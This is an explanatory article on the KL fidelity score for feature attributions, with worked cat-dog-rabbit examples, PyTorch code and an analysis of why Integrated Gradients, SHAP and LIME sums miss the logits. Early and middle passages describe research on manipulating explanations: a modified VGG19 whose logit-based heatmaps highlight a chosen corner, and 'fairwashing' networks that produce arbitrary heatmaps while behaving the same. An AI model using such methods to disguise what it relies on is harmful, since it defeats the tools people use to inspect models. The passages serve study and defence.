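# Fidelity of feature attributions: how closely summed attribution scores reproduce a model's class probabilities

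## What the measure compares, and where it comes from

A feature attribution explains one prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input, such as a word in a sentence or a patch of an image, a score for its share in the result. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) reviewed 312 papers that introduce a method for explaining such models. They found feature attributions in 27 per cent of the papers, more than any other type of explanation. A third of the papers supported their method only with examples that looked right.

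One way to do better is to check whether the scores add up to the prediction, as literal shares of it would. You, Qu and colleagues (2025) measure this in *Sum-of-Parts*. They add the scores for each possible class, convert the totals into probabilities, and measure how far these are from the probabilities the model gave. They call the result fidelity, a word that other researchers use for several different tests.

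### A small classifier and its scores

A made-up classifier sorts photographs into cat, dog and rabbit. Its input is a photograph of a cat, split into four patches that serve as the features. The model computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, which can be any real number. The logits are 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and 0.0 for rabbit. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all three, which gives 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

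The class probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to every logit leaves them unchanged. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) uses this to attack attribution methods. The paper modifies VGG19, a well-known image network, by adding the same quantity to every logit, and makes that quantity depend heavily on the upper left corner of the picture. The class probabilities and the heatmaps computed from them are unchanged, but heatmaps computed from the logits now highlight the corner. Most attribution methods are vulnerable to this attack because by convention they work on the logits, as Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) note in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*.

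An attribution score is the number that a method assigns to one feature, or one group of features, for its contribution to the model's output for one class. Three classes and four patches therefore call for twelve scores. Suppose a method returns these:

| Patch | Cat | Dog | Rabbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ears | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Face | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Body | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Background | −0.2 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
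| **Summed scores** | **1.5** | **1.0** | **−0.5** |
| Logits | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

The residual is the summed score minus the logit for each class, which here gives −0.5, 0 and −0.5. Applying the softmax to the summed scores gives probabilities of 0.574 for cat, 0.348 for dog and 0.078 for rabbit. Cat still ranks first, but by a smaller margin than in the model's own output.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the difference between two such sets of probabilities. For each class, it takes the logarithm of the ratio of the model's probability to the one from the sums, then averages these logarithms, weighting each class by the model's probability for it. The result is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and the divergence for the cat photograph is about 0.025 nats. The KL fidelity score is the average divergence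 over many inputs. Lower scores are better and zero is perfect, contrary to the everyday sense of "fidelity", so You and colleagues write that faithful attributions "should have low fidelity". For comparison, an empty attribution gives every patch a zero for every class. Its sums are all zero, the softmax turns them into a probability of one third for each animal, and the divergence is about 0.27 nats.

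The twelve scores in the table are the kind produced by a post-hoc method, which computes attributions for a trained model without changing it. Many such methods measure contributions against a baseline, a reference input such as a blank image. Integrated Gradients, one of the best known, averages the gradient of the output along a straight line from the baseline to the real input, then multiplies that average, feature by feature, by the difference between the input and the baseline. The scores for a class therefore sum to the logit at the input minus the logit at the baseline, a property called completeness. If the blank image has logits of 0.5, 0.0 and 0.5, subtracting them from the input's logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.0 gives the summed scores in the table. The invented attribution would then be complete but still fail to reproduce the model's probabilities, because its sums equal the change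 in logits from the blank image, while the KL fidelity score uses them in place of the full logits.

Other methods don't guarantee that their scores add up to any particular total. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) notes that the meaning of a score depends on the method. In gradient-based methods, it is typically the gradient at that feature, and in Shapley-based methods, it is the Shapley value, which is the average change in output when the feature is added, taken over every order in which the features could be added. A plain gradient is the rate at which the cat logit would rise as a pixel grew brighter, and these rates need not add up to 2.0.

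A self-attributing neural network computes its output as a weighted sum of terms, each from a known subset of the features. These terms are the attribution scores, so the scores add up exactly to the output. Earlier networks of this kind required specific architectures, which made it hard to reuse existing trained models. The method in *Sum-of-Parts* builds one around an ordinary pre-trained model, called the backbone, which is the same kind of model that post-hoc methods explain. You and colleagues report that fidelity is zero by construction for self-attributing networks and above zero for every post-hoc method they tried.

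### Fidelity, faithfulness and some namesakes

You and colleagues list fidelity among the classic metrics of faithfulness and take this last result, the non-zero values, as evidence that post-hoc attributions are not faithful to the model's prediction. In an earlier survey, Nauta and colleagues had warned against treating fidelity as a measure of faithfulness. They sort tests of explanations under twelve properties. Faithfulness, which they call correctness, is the degree to which an explanation reflects how the model reached its output. They place fidelity under a separate property, "output-completeness", which is the extent to which the explanation covers the model's output. They write that fidelity does not evaluate correctness, "although sometimes presented as such", because a comparison of outputs cannot guarantee that the reasoning behind them is the same.

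In the cat photograph, swapping the ears' score for cat (0.9) with the background's (−0.2) leaves the column's sum at 1.5 and the KL fidelity score unchanged. In the original attribution, the ears count towards cat and the background counts against it. The swap reverses this, so at most one of the two attributions can be right about what the model relied on.

Faithfulness also differs from plausibility, which is how reasonable an explanation looks to a person. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) credits Jacovi and Goldberg with drawing this distinction and with criticizing work on language models for often blurring it. Nauta and colleagues give the common example of a bad classifier that tells huskies from wolves by the snow behind them. A heatmap that highlights the snow looks wrong to people who know dogs, but it accurately shows what the classifier uses.

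The word "fidelity" has several meanings, and one common one is a masking test. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) defines fidelity+ as the change in the model's probability, or in its accuracy, after the features with the highest scores are masked. For the cat, that would mean covering the ears, running the classifier again and recording how far the probability falls from 0.665. A larger fall is better. Fidelity− is how often the predicted class stays the same after the features with the lowest scores are masked, and a higher value is again better. Both tests require running the model again on masked images, while the KL fidelity score needs only the original output and the table of scores.

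Yeh and colleagues proposed infidelity, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes as one of the standard measures. It perturbs the input, uses the scores to predict how the output will change, and takes the mean squared error between the predicted and actual changes. Lower is again better. A reader who sees "fidelity of 0.9" in a results table therefore needs to know which measure produced it. A fidelity+ of 0.9 is excellent, because it means that masking the top features lowered the probability by 90 percentage points, but a KL fidelity of 0.9 for the cat photograph would be more than three times worse than the score of an all-zero attribution.

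### How an attribution came to have an output

The term "fidelity" was first applied to surrogate models, such as a decision tree trained to imitate a neural network. Researchers give both models the same inputs and report how often they agree. Nauta and colleagues build on this practice and define fidelity as the agreement between the model's output and the explanation's output on the same input. Their survey lists 24 papers that apply this measure. They most often report the share of inputs on which the two make the same decision, but some report an absolute or squared error, and a few use variations such as KL divergence.

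All of this assumes that the explanation has an output. A decision tree has one, but a heatmap does not, and there is no obvious way to feed it a photograph and get a class. To get an output from a set of scores, You and colleagues sum them for each class and apply the softmax. They cite Nauta and colleagues for the idea that fidelity assesses whether attributions sum to the model's prediction, but the survey's definition is broader and does not mention sums. Summing is one interpretation of that definition, natural enough for an additive method but less so for a method whose scores are rates.

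You and colleagues cite three earlier works for the KL divergence: Yu and Varshney, Chen and colleagues, and Anders and colleagues. Nauta and colleagues list the same three works for the KL variant in their survey, which is very probably where the citations come from. None of the three compares a model's probabilities with summed attribution scores.

The closest precedent is *Scalable Explanation of Inferences on Large Graphs* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2019). Their models are networks of random variables, such as the accounts and businesses on a review site, where each node's probability of being fraudulent depends on its neighbours. Belief propagation passes messages along the links until each node's distribution over the classes, called its belief, stops changing. To explain the belief at one node, Chen and colleagues search for a small subgraph without loops and run belief propagation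 again on that subgraph alone. They then add the KL divergences between the original and new beliefs in both directions, and call the sum a measure of faithfulness.

One of their examples has three nodes, with X linked to Y and to Z. The starting probabilities for the two classes are 0.5 and 0.5 at X, 0.8 and 0.2 at Y, and 0.1 and 0.9 at Z. Each link strongly favours the two nodes having the same class. Under their message-passing formulas, X's belief is about 0.32 and 0.68 on the full graph, but 0.11 and 0.89 on the subgraph that keeps only X and Z. The divergence between the two beliefs, in their two-way version, is roughly 0.28 nats. X by itself, at 0.5 and 0.5, scores 0.14, so here an explanation that includes a neighbour does worse than one with none. Like the measure in this report, theirs compares the model's class probabilities with those of an explanation. But their explanation is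 a smaller model that produces its own probabilities by inference, so there are no feature scores to sum.

Anders and colleagues show that, for a given network, one can build another that behaves the same on the data but produces whatever explanations one chooses. In their image experiments, they trained the second network to produce heatmaps in the shape of the number 42 for every picture. To check that its behaviour otherwise matched the original's, they measured the mean squared error and the KL divergence between the two networks' class scores. This comparison does not involve the explanations. Nauta and colleagues cite the paper both as an example of the KL variant and, in the same passage, as evidence that fidelity cannot establish correctness, but it fits the second citation much better.

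Work on music is even less closely related to this measure. *Towards Deep Interpretability (MUS-ROVER II)* (Yu and Varshney, 2017) describes a program that learns rules of composition from Bach's chorales. *MUS-ROVER*, a set of slides by Yu and Varshney on the same project, outlines the program's main loop. A component called the "teacher" finds the property of the notes whose distribution in the program's own music diverges most from its distribution in the input music, and the program learns that property next. Both distributions describe pieces of music, and no classifier is involved, so there is no prediction to attribute. The divergence is used to guide learning, and the teacher selects for large values.

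DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, keeps an online catalogue of evaluation measures. Its entry on fidelity, which concerns surrogates and black-box models, also lists KL divergence and cites Chen and colleagues and Anders and colleagues. Scoring an explanation by its outputs is thus well established, and the graph work has already used KL divergence to do so. The form with summed scores appears to start with *Sum-of-Parts*, although an earlier use in some little-cited paper would be easy to miss. Figures from the older papers therefore can't be compared with those from the new ones. In particular, Chen and colleagues add up both directions of the divergence, while You and colleagues use only the one that starts from the model's probabilities.

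## Computing the score step by step

You and colleagues define the score in one line:

Fidelity = E [ KL( p̂(x) ‖ p̃(x) ) ], with p̂(x) = softmax(f(x)) and p̃(x) = softmax(Σ αᵢ)

Here E is the average over all the test inputs x, f(x) is the list of logits, and αᵢ holds the attribution scores of feature i, one per class. The model's own probabilities are p̂, and those from the summed scores are p̃. For a single input, the divergence is

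KL(p̂ ‖ p̃) = Σ p̂_c · ln(p̂_c / p̃_c), summed over the classes c

### The procedure

1. Run the model on the input and keep the logits, before any softmax.
2. Compute an attribution for every class, including those the model thinks unlikely.
3. For each class, add up the scores of all the features. Keep their signs and their scale as the method returned them.
4. Apply a log-softmax, which gives the logarithms of the softmax probabilities, to the logits and to the summed scores.
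5. For each class, subtract the explanation's log-probability from the model's and multiply the difference by the model's probability. The total over the classes is the divergence for this input.
6. Repeat for every input and take the mean.
7. Report the mean with an error bar, and state what the error bar is.

In PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, steps 3 to 7 take five lines:

```python
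# logits: inputs x classes; attributions: inputs x features x classes
log_p = torch.log_softmax(logits, dim=1)
log_q = torch.log_softmax(attributions.sum(dim=1), dim=1)
kl = (log_p.exp() * (log_p - log_q)).sum(dim=1)
score = kl.mean()
std_error = kl.std() / len(kl) ** 0.5
```

Step 4 uses a log-softmax because a plain softmax followed by a logarithm can fail. The smallest positive number that fits in the usual 32-bit format is about 10⁻⁴⁵. If the summed score for one class is more than about 103 below the highest, its probability rounds to zero, its logarithm is minus infinity and the divergence becomes infinite. Sums over thousands of pixels can easily lie that far apart. A log-softmax avoids computing the tiny probability, so the result stays finite.

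The error bar needs a label because several different quantities can follow a "±". If four photographs have divergences of 0.02, 0.05, 0.07 and 0.30 nats, their mean is 0.11, their standard deviation is 0.13, and the standard error of the mean is 0.06. The error bar could also show the spread between runs, since some methods involve chance. LIME, for example, fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on randomly masked copies of the input, so a second run gives somewhat different scores. The median is also worth checking, because a divergence can't fall below zero but has no upper limit, and a few bad inputs can therefore dominate the mean, as 0.30 does here.

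Step 2 takes the most computation. A heatmap normally explains only the predicted class, but the softmax needs a sum for every class, so k classes require k attributions per input. ImageNet, the standard benchmark for image classification, has 1,000 classes. You et al. use an image model that divides each picture into 196 patches, so attributions for all the classes would contain 196,000 scores per picture. Their experiments on ImageNet-S, a version with outlined objects, use one picture for each of 919 classes. A test set of that size would require 919,000 attributions per method.

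How much computing this takes depends on the method. A gradient method needs a separate backward pass through the network for each class. Integrated Gradients needs one for each class at each step along its path, so explaining one picture for all 1,000 classes with 20 steps takes 20,000 backward passes. LIME needs less computing because each run on a masked picture returns all 1,000 logits, so only the fitting has to be repeated for each class. You et al. count the forward passes each method needs: one for Integrated Gradients and other gradient methods, 20 for LIME and SHAP (a method based on Shapley values), and a number that grows with the square of the number of features for Archipelago, which tests features in pairs. By that count gradient methods need the least computing, but it leaves out backward passes, and with 1,000 classes to explain the order can reverse.

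### A worked example

The classifier of cats, dogs and rabbits now receives a clearer photograph of the cat, and its logits are 4, 2 and 0. Their exponentials are 54.60, 7.39 and 1, which sum to 62.99. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of 0.867 for cat, 0.117 for dog and 0.016 for rabbit.

Suppose the attribution scores sum to 3, 2 and 0. They match the logits for dog and rabbit but fall short by 1 for cat. The exponentials are now 20.09, 7.39 and 1, which total 28.47. The shortfall for cat changes all three probabilities, which are now 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035.

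| Class | Model p̂ | Explanation p̃ | ln(p̂ / p̃) | Weighted by p̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.867 | 0.705 | 0.206 | 0.179 |
| Dog | 0.117 | 0.259 | −0.794 | −0.093 |
| Rabbit | 0.016 | 0.035 | −0.794 | −0.013 |
| **Total** | | | | **0.073** |

The score for this photograph is therefore about 0.073 nats. Individual classes can contribute negative amounts, as dog and rabbit do here, but the total can't be negative. An empty attribution, which gives each class a probability of one third, scores about 0.658 nats on the same photograph.

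### What the residual does to the score

The same 0.073 can be had from the residual r of each class and the model's probabilities. This follows from the formula in a few lines. The softmax divides each exponential by a total. Call that total Z for the logits and Z′ for the summed scores. The log-probability of a class is then its logit minus ln Z in the model, and its summed score minus ln Z′ in the explanation. Subtracting one from the other gives

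ln(p̂_c / p̃_c) = ln(Z′ / Z) − r_c

Since each summed score is a logit plus a residual, Z′ is the sum of exp(f_c + r_c) over the classes. Dividing it by Z leaves the average of exp(r), in which each class has the model's probability as its weight. With E now standing for this weighted average over classes, the divergence is

KL(p̂ ‖ p̃) = ln E[exp(r)] − E[r]

In the example, r is −1 for cat and 0 for the others. The average of exp(r) is 0.867 × 0.368 + 0.133 × 1 = 0.452, and its logarithm is −0.794. Subtracting the average of r, which is −0.867, again gives 0.073.

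Three properties of the score follow from this expression. First, the score is zero exactly when the residual is the same for every class. The exponential curve bends upwards, so the logarithm of an average of exponentials exceeds the average of the exponents unless all the exponents are equal. The score is therefore zero whenever the sums differ from the logits by the same amount for every class, even if that amount is not zero.

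Second, for small residuals the score is about half the variance of r, again weighted by the model's probabilities. Halving a small residual therefore cuts the score to about a quarter. If the sum for cat fell short by 0.1 instead of 1, half the variance would be 0.00058 and the exact score 0.00059. At a shortfall of 1 the approximation is rough, since half the variance is 0.058 and the exact score is 0.073.

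Third, adding the same constant to every class's sum doesn't change the probabilities, but changing the scale of the sums does. Lerma and Lucas (2023) explain in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* that adding t to every entry multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division. A feature that raises all the logits at the same rate, like the corner of the picture in the attack on VGG19, therefore adds equally to every class's sum and doesn't affect the probabilities.

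Multiplying all the scores by a constant, however, scales the gaps between classes. The table shows the formula applied to several sets of sums for the same photograph, whose logits are 4, 2 and 0.

| Summed scores | How they relate to the logits | Score in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 0 | equal | 0 |
| 14, 12, 10 | 10 added to each | 0 |
| 3, 2, 0 | cat too low by 1 | 0.073 |
| 2, 1, 0 | halved | 0.116 |
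| 8, 4, 0 | doubled | 0.174 |
| 0, 0, 0 | empty attribution | 0.658 |
| 4, 2, 6 | rabbit too high by 6 | 1.90 |
| 40, 20, 0 | multiplied by 10 | 2.54 |

The KL fidelity score depends on the scale of the attribution scores, so it is a mistake to compute it from scores that an earlier step has rescaled for display. A tenfold change of scale gives a perfect attribution a KL fidelity score almost four times worse than that of an empty one. A heatmap usually doesn't show a change of scale, because plotting software stretches the scores to fill the colour range. Tests that use only the ranking of the features, such as masking the top ones, don't detect it either.

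Skipping the classes that the model considers unlikely would save time but can miss large errors. In the row where the sum for rabbit is too high by 6, the model gives rabbit a probability of only 0.016 and the sums for the other two classes are exact, yet the score is 1.90. The formula uses the exponential of an overestimate, so a large enough one outweighs a small probability. With 1,000 classes, this can happen in any of hundreds of unlikely ones, and there is no way to tell which without computing their sums.

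The weights also make the score depend on the model's confidence. Suppose the attribution sum falls 1 short of the logit for the top class and is exact for every other class. The score is then 0.120 if the model gives the top class a probability of 0.5, 0.073 at 0.867, and 0.007 at 0.99. Scores can therefore differ between two models or datasets because the classifier's confidence differs, even when the sums miss the logits by equal margins.

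Adding the same constant to every summed attribution doesn't change the score. This is harmless in a classifier, where such a constant carries no information, but in a regression it does carry information. One task in You and colleagues is to estimate the average density of matter in the universe and how unevenly that matter is distributed, using maps of its mass. The outputs are two numbers rather than probabilities, so the paper applies an extra softmax to them to make the KL divergence computable. The score then depends only on the difference between the two numbers. If the model predicts 0.3 and 0.8 while the attributions sum to 0.5 and 1.0, the score is a perfect zero, though both sums are off by 0.2. The squared error between the sums and the outputs would be a more natural choice for such a task.

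### The score of an empty attribution

A score of 0.073 means little without something to compare it with. An empty attribution provides this at no cost, because its score depends only on the model's probabilities. With k classes its p̃ is 1/k for each, and the formula reduces to

KL(p̂ ‖ 1/k) = ln k − H(p̂)

where H is the entropy, the average of −ln p̂ under the model's own probabilities. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is zero when the model is certain of one class and reaches ln k when all the classes are equally likely. In the example it is 0.441, and subtracting that from ln 3, which is 1.099, gives the 0.658 from before.

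An empty attribution can never score worse than ln k, which is 6.91 nats for 1,000 classes and 0.69 for two. Its score comes close to this ceiling when the model is confident. For example, if a 1,000-class model gives 0.9 to its first choice and divides the rest evenly, its prediction has an entropy of 1.02 nats, so the empty attribution scores 5.89. For a whole test set, the reference value is ln k minus the mean entropy of the predictions. Anyone with the model's outputs can compute this value before running any attribution method.

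The ceiling applies only to the empty attribution. If the sums in the example were reversed, to 0, 2 and 4, the score would be 3.40, about three times ln 3. Any method that scores above the reference value would match the model's probabilities better if all its attribution scores were set to zero. Because the ceiling depends on the number of classes, the same score can mean different things on different tasks. A score of 0.6 nats is close to the ceiling with two classes but only a small fraction of it with 1,000.

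### Choices that change the number

The one-line definition leaves room for mistakes, and most of them produce a plausible figure instead of an error message. Published code is the best guide to what someone did. In the repository for *Sum-of-Parts (SOP) Models*, You, Qu and colleagues (2024) list "ImageNet Fidelity" among the evaluations they demonstrate. They say the scripts they ran are in a separate folder, src/sop/run, so anyone trying to reproduce a figure should check the choices below in both places.

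The direction of the divergence matters because KL is not symmetric. The worked example scores 0.073 with the model's probabilities first and 0.089 with the explanation's first, and the sum of both directions is 0.161. The gap is wider for an empty attribution, which scores 0.658 with the model's probabilities first and 1.04 with the explanation's first. If the logits were 40, 20 and 0, the empty attribution would score 1.10 with the model's probabilities first, just under the ceiling of ln 3, but 18.9 with the explanation's first, where there is no ceiling.

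It is easy to compute the divergence in the wrong direction with PyTorch's *KLDivLoss*. Its documentation describes the first argument as the model's output and the second as the observations, which is the usual arrangement in training, and the function computes the divergence from the second to the first. For the fidelity score, the summed scores should be the first argument and the model's probabilities the second. Following the documentation literally and putting the model's probabilities first gives the reverse divergence.

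The function also expects logarithms as its first argument. In the forum thread *Torch.nn.functional.kl_div result different from TF/Scipy implementation*, a user finds that two other libraries agree on a value and PyTorch gives a different one. The reply points out that the first argument should be log-probabilities. Passing plain probabilities always gives a negative result (−1.08 in the worked example), which reveals the mistake because KL divergence is never negative. Passing the raw sums without a softmax is harder to notice, because the result can have either sign.

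The next problem is averaging. By default, the function divides the total by both the number of inputs and the number of classes. The "batchmean" option divides only by the number of inputs, and PyTorch warns that the default "doesn't return the true KL divergence value". A user in another thread, *KLDiv loss reduction*, quotes a warning that the default would change in the next major release, but the documentation still describes the old behaviour. With three classes, the default reduces the example's score from 0.073 to 0.024. With 1,000 classes, an empty attribution near the ceiling would score about 0.007, which looks like an excellent result. The five lines of code above don't use the function, so they avoid all three problems.

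The base of the logarithm only changes the unit, but readers have to guess the unit if a paper doesn't name it. The example's score of 0.073 nats equals 0.105 bits (base 2). With 1,000 classes, an empty attribution scores at most 6.91 nats, or 9.97 bits. A score of 8 would therefore be worse than any empty attribution if it is in nats, but might be better than one if it is in bits.

Many attribution tools return a map only for the predicted class, but the formula needs a sum for every class. Copying the map to every class makes all the sums equal, so the softmax returns equal probabilities and the score is that of an empty attribution, however good the map is. Filling in zeros for the other classes is no better in general, because the score then depends on a constant that doesn't affect the model's behaviour. In the example, an exact sum of 4 for cat and zeros for dog and rabbit give a score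 of 0.128. Adding 10 to each of the model's logits leaves its predictions unchanged, but the exact sum for cat becomes 14 and, with zeros still filled in for dog and rabbit, the score rises to 1.42.

With only one map, the sensible test is to compare its sum directly with the output it explains. This test needs one attribution per input instead of 1,000, but it doesn't cover the other classes, and its result changes if a constant is added to the logits.

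### Logits or probabilities

The most serious mistake is to explain the wrong output. An attribution method can explain a class's logit or its probability, and the choice often goes unstated. Current methods "lack a clear distinction" between the two, according to *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024). The paper tests how well methods locate a trigger, a pattern planted in the input to steer the model. Methods built on class activation maps, such as Grad-CAM, tend to do better in this test when they explain probabilities, while methods that integrate gradients do better with logits. Results for plain gradient methods fluctuate.

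The KL fidelity score applies a softmax to the sums, so the sums should be logits. If they already equal the model's probabilities, the score applies a second softmax. In the worked example, sums that match the probabilities exactly would be 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The softmax turns them into 0.526, 0.249 and 0.225, which gives a score of about 0.30. This is four times worse than the score for the attribution that missed the cat logit by 1.

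The error from the second softmax grows with the number of classes. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so after the second softmax no class can have more than about 2.7 times the probability of any other. When a 1,000-class model gives one class a probability of 1, sums that reproduce its probabilities exactly still score 5.91 nats, only 1 nat better than an empty attribution.

The measure conflicts with the advice of Lerma and Lucas, who recommend explaining probabilities rather than logits in most cases. One of their arguments is that the gradient of the correct class's probability is enough to determine a feature's effect on the cross-entropy loss, which training minimizes, whereas with logits one needs the gradients for all the classes. They make an exception for Grad-CAM, whose gradients tend to vanish when the model is nearly certain, and note that its original version uses logits while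 some implementations use probabilities. They also hold that Integrated Gradients must use probabilities to remain independent of how the model is built. A researcher who follows this advice will get poor KL fidelity scores even from attributions that add up perfectly.

Log-probabilities, which Lerma and Lucas suggest as a third option, avoid the conflict. A log-probability is the logit minus ln Z, and ln Z is the same for every class, so sums that reproduce the log-probabilities score zero. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and exact Shapley values are also linear, meaning that the attribution of a difference between two outputs is the difference between their attributions. With these methods, switching from logits to log-probabilities therefore changes each feature's scores by the same amount for every class, and the KL fidelity score does not change. In preliminary tests with Grad-CAM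 and a variant of it, Lerma and Lucas found that heatmaps from log-probabilities were, with few exceptions, hard to tell from those based on probabilities, although only log-probabilities are on the right scale for the softmax.

Dropping the second softmax doesn't always work for attributions of probabilities, because the sums must then serve as probabilities themselves, and often they can't. Suppose a complete method explains the example's probabilities against a blank image, for which the model gives each animal a probability of one third. The sums are the changes from that baseline: 0.53 for cat, −0.22 for dog and −0.32 for rabbit. The KL divergence is undefined for negative probabilities, so the attributions have to be recomputed on the logits.

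## Why the scores of post-hoc methods do not add up to the prediction

A KL fidelity score above zero means that the gap between the summed scores and the logits varies by class. The reason depends on the method. Integrated Gradients leaves out a term that can be computed with one extra run of the model. RISE, which averages the model's output over randomly masked images, has no constraint relating the sum of its scores to the output.

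### The missing baseline

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define Integrated Gradients by the equation

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the output for one class, x the input and x′ the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. At any point on this path, multiplying each gradient by its feature's distance and adding over the features gives the rate at which the output is changing. The integral adds up these changes from one end to the other, so

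Σ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

DeepLIFT starts from the same requirement and works backwards to the scores. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, call it "summation-to-delta":

Σ C(xᵢ) = t − t⁰

Here C(xᵢ) is the contribution of feature xᵢ, t is the output, and t⁰ is the output on a reference input, the method's term for a baseline. The method works backwards through the network and replaces each gradient with the change in a neuron's output divided by the change in its input, both measured from the reference. For example, the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 its gradient is zero, but compared with a reference of x = 0, the output has risen by 1 and x has risen by 2. The ratio is one half, and multiplying it by the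 change in x gives x a contribution of 1, the whole change in output.

SHAP uses Shapley values, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, write as

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over all subsets S of the other features, M is the number of features, and f(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before feature i. Within any one order, the steps lead from the output with nothing known to the output with everything known, and the intermediate values cancel. The average over orders therefore has the same total:

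f(x) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢ

The term φ₀ is the model's average output. It belongs to no feature, so a sum over the features omits it.

For all three methods, the residual is minus the baseline logits or, for SHAP, minus the average logits. The KL fidelity score is zero only if those logits are the same for every class. For example, if the photograph has logits 4, 2 and 0 and a blank baseline image has logits 1, 0 and 0, a complete attribution sums to 3, 2 and 0. These are the sums that scored 0.073 nats in the worked example. Adding the baseline logits back gives 4, 2 and 0, which brings the score to zero.

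The softmax of the summed scores gives each class its probability at the input divided by its probability at the baseline, rescaled so that the total is one, because subtracting logits corresponds to dividing probabilities. On the blank baseline image, the model's probabilities are 0.576 for cat and 0.212 for each of the other two classes. Dividing the input's probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016 by these and rescaling gives the 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035 of the worked example.

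The score therefore depends on which baseline the researcher picks. Sundararajan and colleagues treat a black image as the natural choice for object recognition but note that an image of pure noise also contains no objects. If a noise image had logits of 0, 0 and 1, a complete attribution would sum to 4, 2 and −1 and score 0.006 nats. That is about a twelfth of the score with the blank image, although neither attribution contains an error.

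The advice to choose a baseline with a near-zero output doesn't ensure that summed logit attributions reproduce the class probabilities. It refers to the probability of the class being explained, and many classes can have tiny probabilities whose logits are far apart. If a black image gets 0.01 for one class and 0.0001 for another, both probabilities are near zero, but the logits differ by 4.6.

The normalization that Shrikumar and colleagues propose for softmax models does not bring the probabilities computed from the summed contributions any closer to the model's. It subtracts from each contribution the feature's mean contribution over all classes. This shifts every class's sum by the same amount, so the softmax of the sums does not change. For example, sums of 3, 2 and 0 become 1.33, 0.33 and −1.67, and the differences between them stay the same.

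To correct the mismatch, run the model once on the baseline and add its logits to the summed attributions before the softmax. For SHAP, the term to add is φ₀, which has one value per class. Some researchers average attributions over many random baselines. According to *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024), the scores then sum to the output minus the mean output over the baselines, so the term to add is the mean of the baseline logits. With this correction, an exact, complete attribution has a fidelity error of zero for every model and input, apart from numerical error.

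### Too few steps or samples

Software usually can't compute the integral in Integrated Gradients exactly, so Sundararajan and colleagues replace it with the average of m gradients, taken at equal steps along the path and ending at the input. For the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the score should be 1. The approximation gives 0.67 with three steps, 0.80 with five and 0.96 with 25. With one step, the score is 0 because the only gradient is taken at the input, where it is zero.

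Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the result within 5 per cent, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation model. They advise developers to compare the total with F(x) − F(x′) and to add steps if the two disagree. An error of this size has little effect on the KL fidelity score. If the sums for the photograph were 5 per cent too small, at 3.8, 1.9 and 0, the score would be 0.0008 nats. Leaving out the baseline gave a score about ninety times as large.

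With a single step, the Integrated Gradients formula reduces to the gradient at the input times the input's distance from the baseline, and the scores are no longer guaranteed to add up to the change in the model's output between the two. You and colleagues count a single forward pass for Integrated Gradients. If that means one step rather than several steps processed as a batch, their attributions were not complete to begin with.

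SHAP scores are defined over all subsets of the features, but an image of 196 patches has about 10⁵⁹ subsets, so every practical version of SHAP uses a sample of them. Lundberg and Lee describe two sampling methods, which affect the total differently. One of them, Shapley sampling, estimates each feature's score separately, so the errors accumulate in the sum. If the errors in the scores of 196 patches are independent and each has a standard deviation of 0.05, the error in the summed score has a standard deviation of 0.7.

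Kernel SHAP fits all the scores together by regression and constrains them to sum to f(x) − φ₀, so the total is exact however few subsets are sampled. Twenty masked images are too few to determine 196 separate scores, but the scores would still add up. An exact total therefore doesn't show that the sample was large enough.

### LIME's surrogate

LIME also fits a regression, but without a condition on the total. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe each masked copy of the input by a list z′ of ones and zeros for the visible and hidden parts. They look for the linear model g(z′) = w · z′ that minimizes

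Σ π(z) · ( f(z) − g(z′) )² + Ω(g)

The sum runs over the masked copies z. The factor π(z) gives more weight to copies close to the original, Ω(g) penalizes complicated explanations, and the fitted weights w are the attribution scores. Their total is the value of the linear model at the original input, where every part is visible. The formula does not require this value to equal the output of the model being explained. The original is at most one of many points used in the fit, and the linear model that best fits them all may be inaccurate there.

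Suppose a picture has two patches, ears and face, and the cat logit is 4 when both are visible and 0 otherwise. If LIME fits all four combinations with equal weights, each patch scores 1.33, and the scores sum to 2.67 instead of 4. Giving the complete picture ten times as much weight raises the sum to 3.81. Kernel SHAP gives infinite weight to the complete picture and the empty one, which forces the sum to 4, with a score of 2 for each patch. Lundberg and Lee regard LIME's choice of weights as heuristic and show that it can't guarantee both a correct total and consistency. Consistency means that a feature's score doesn't fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

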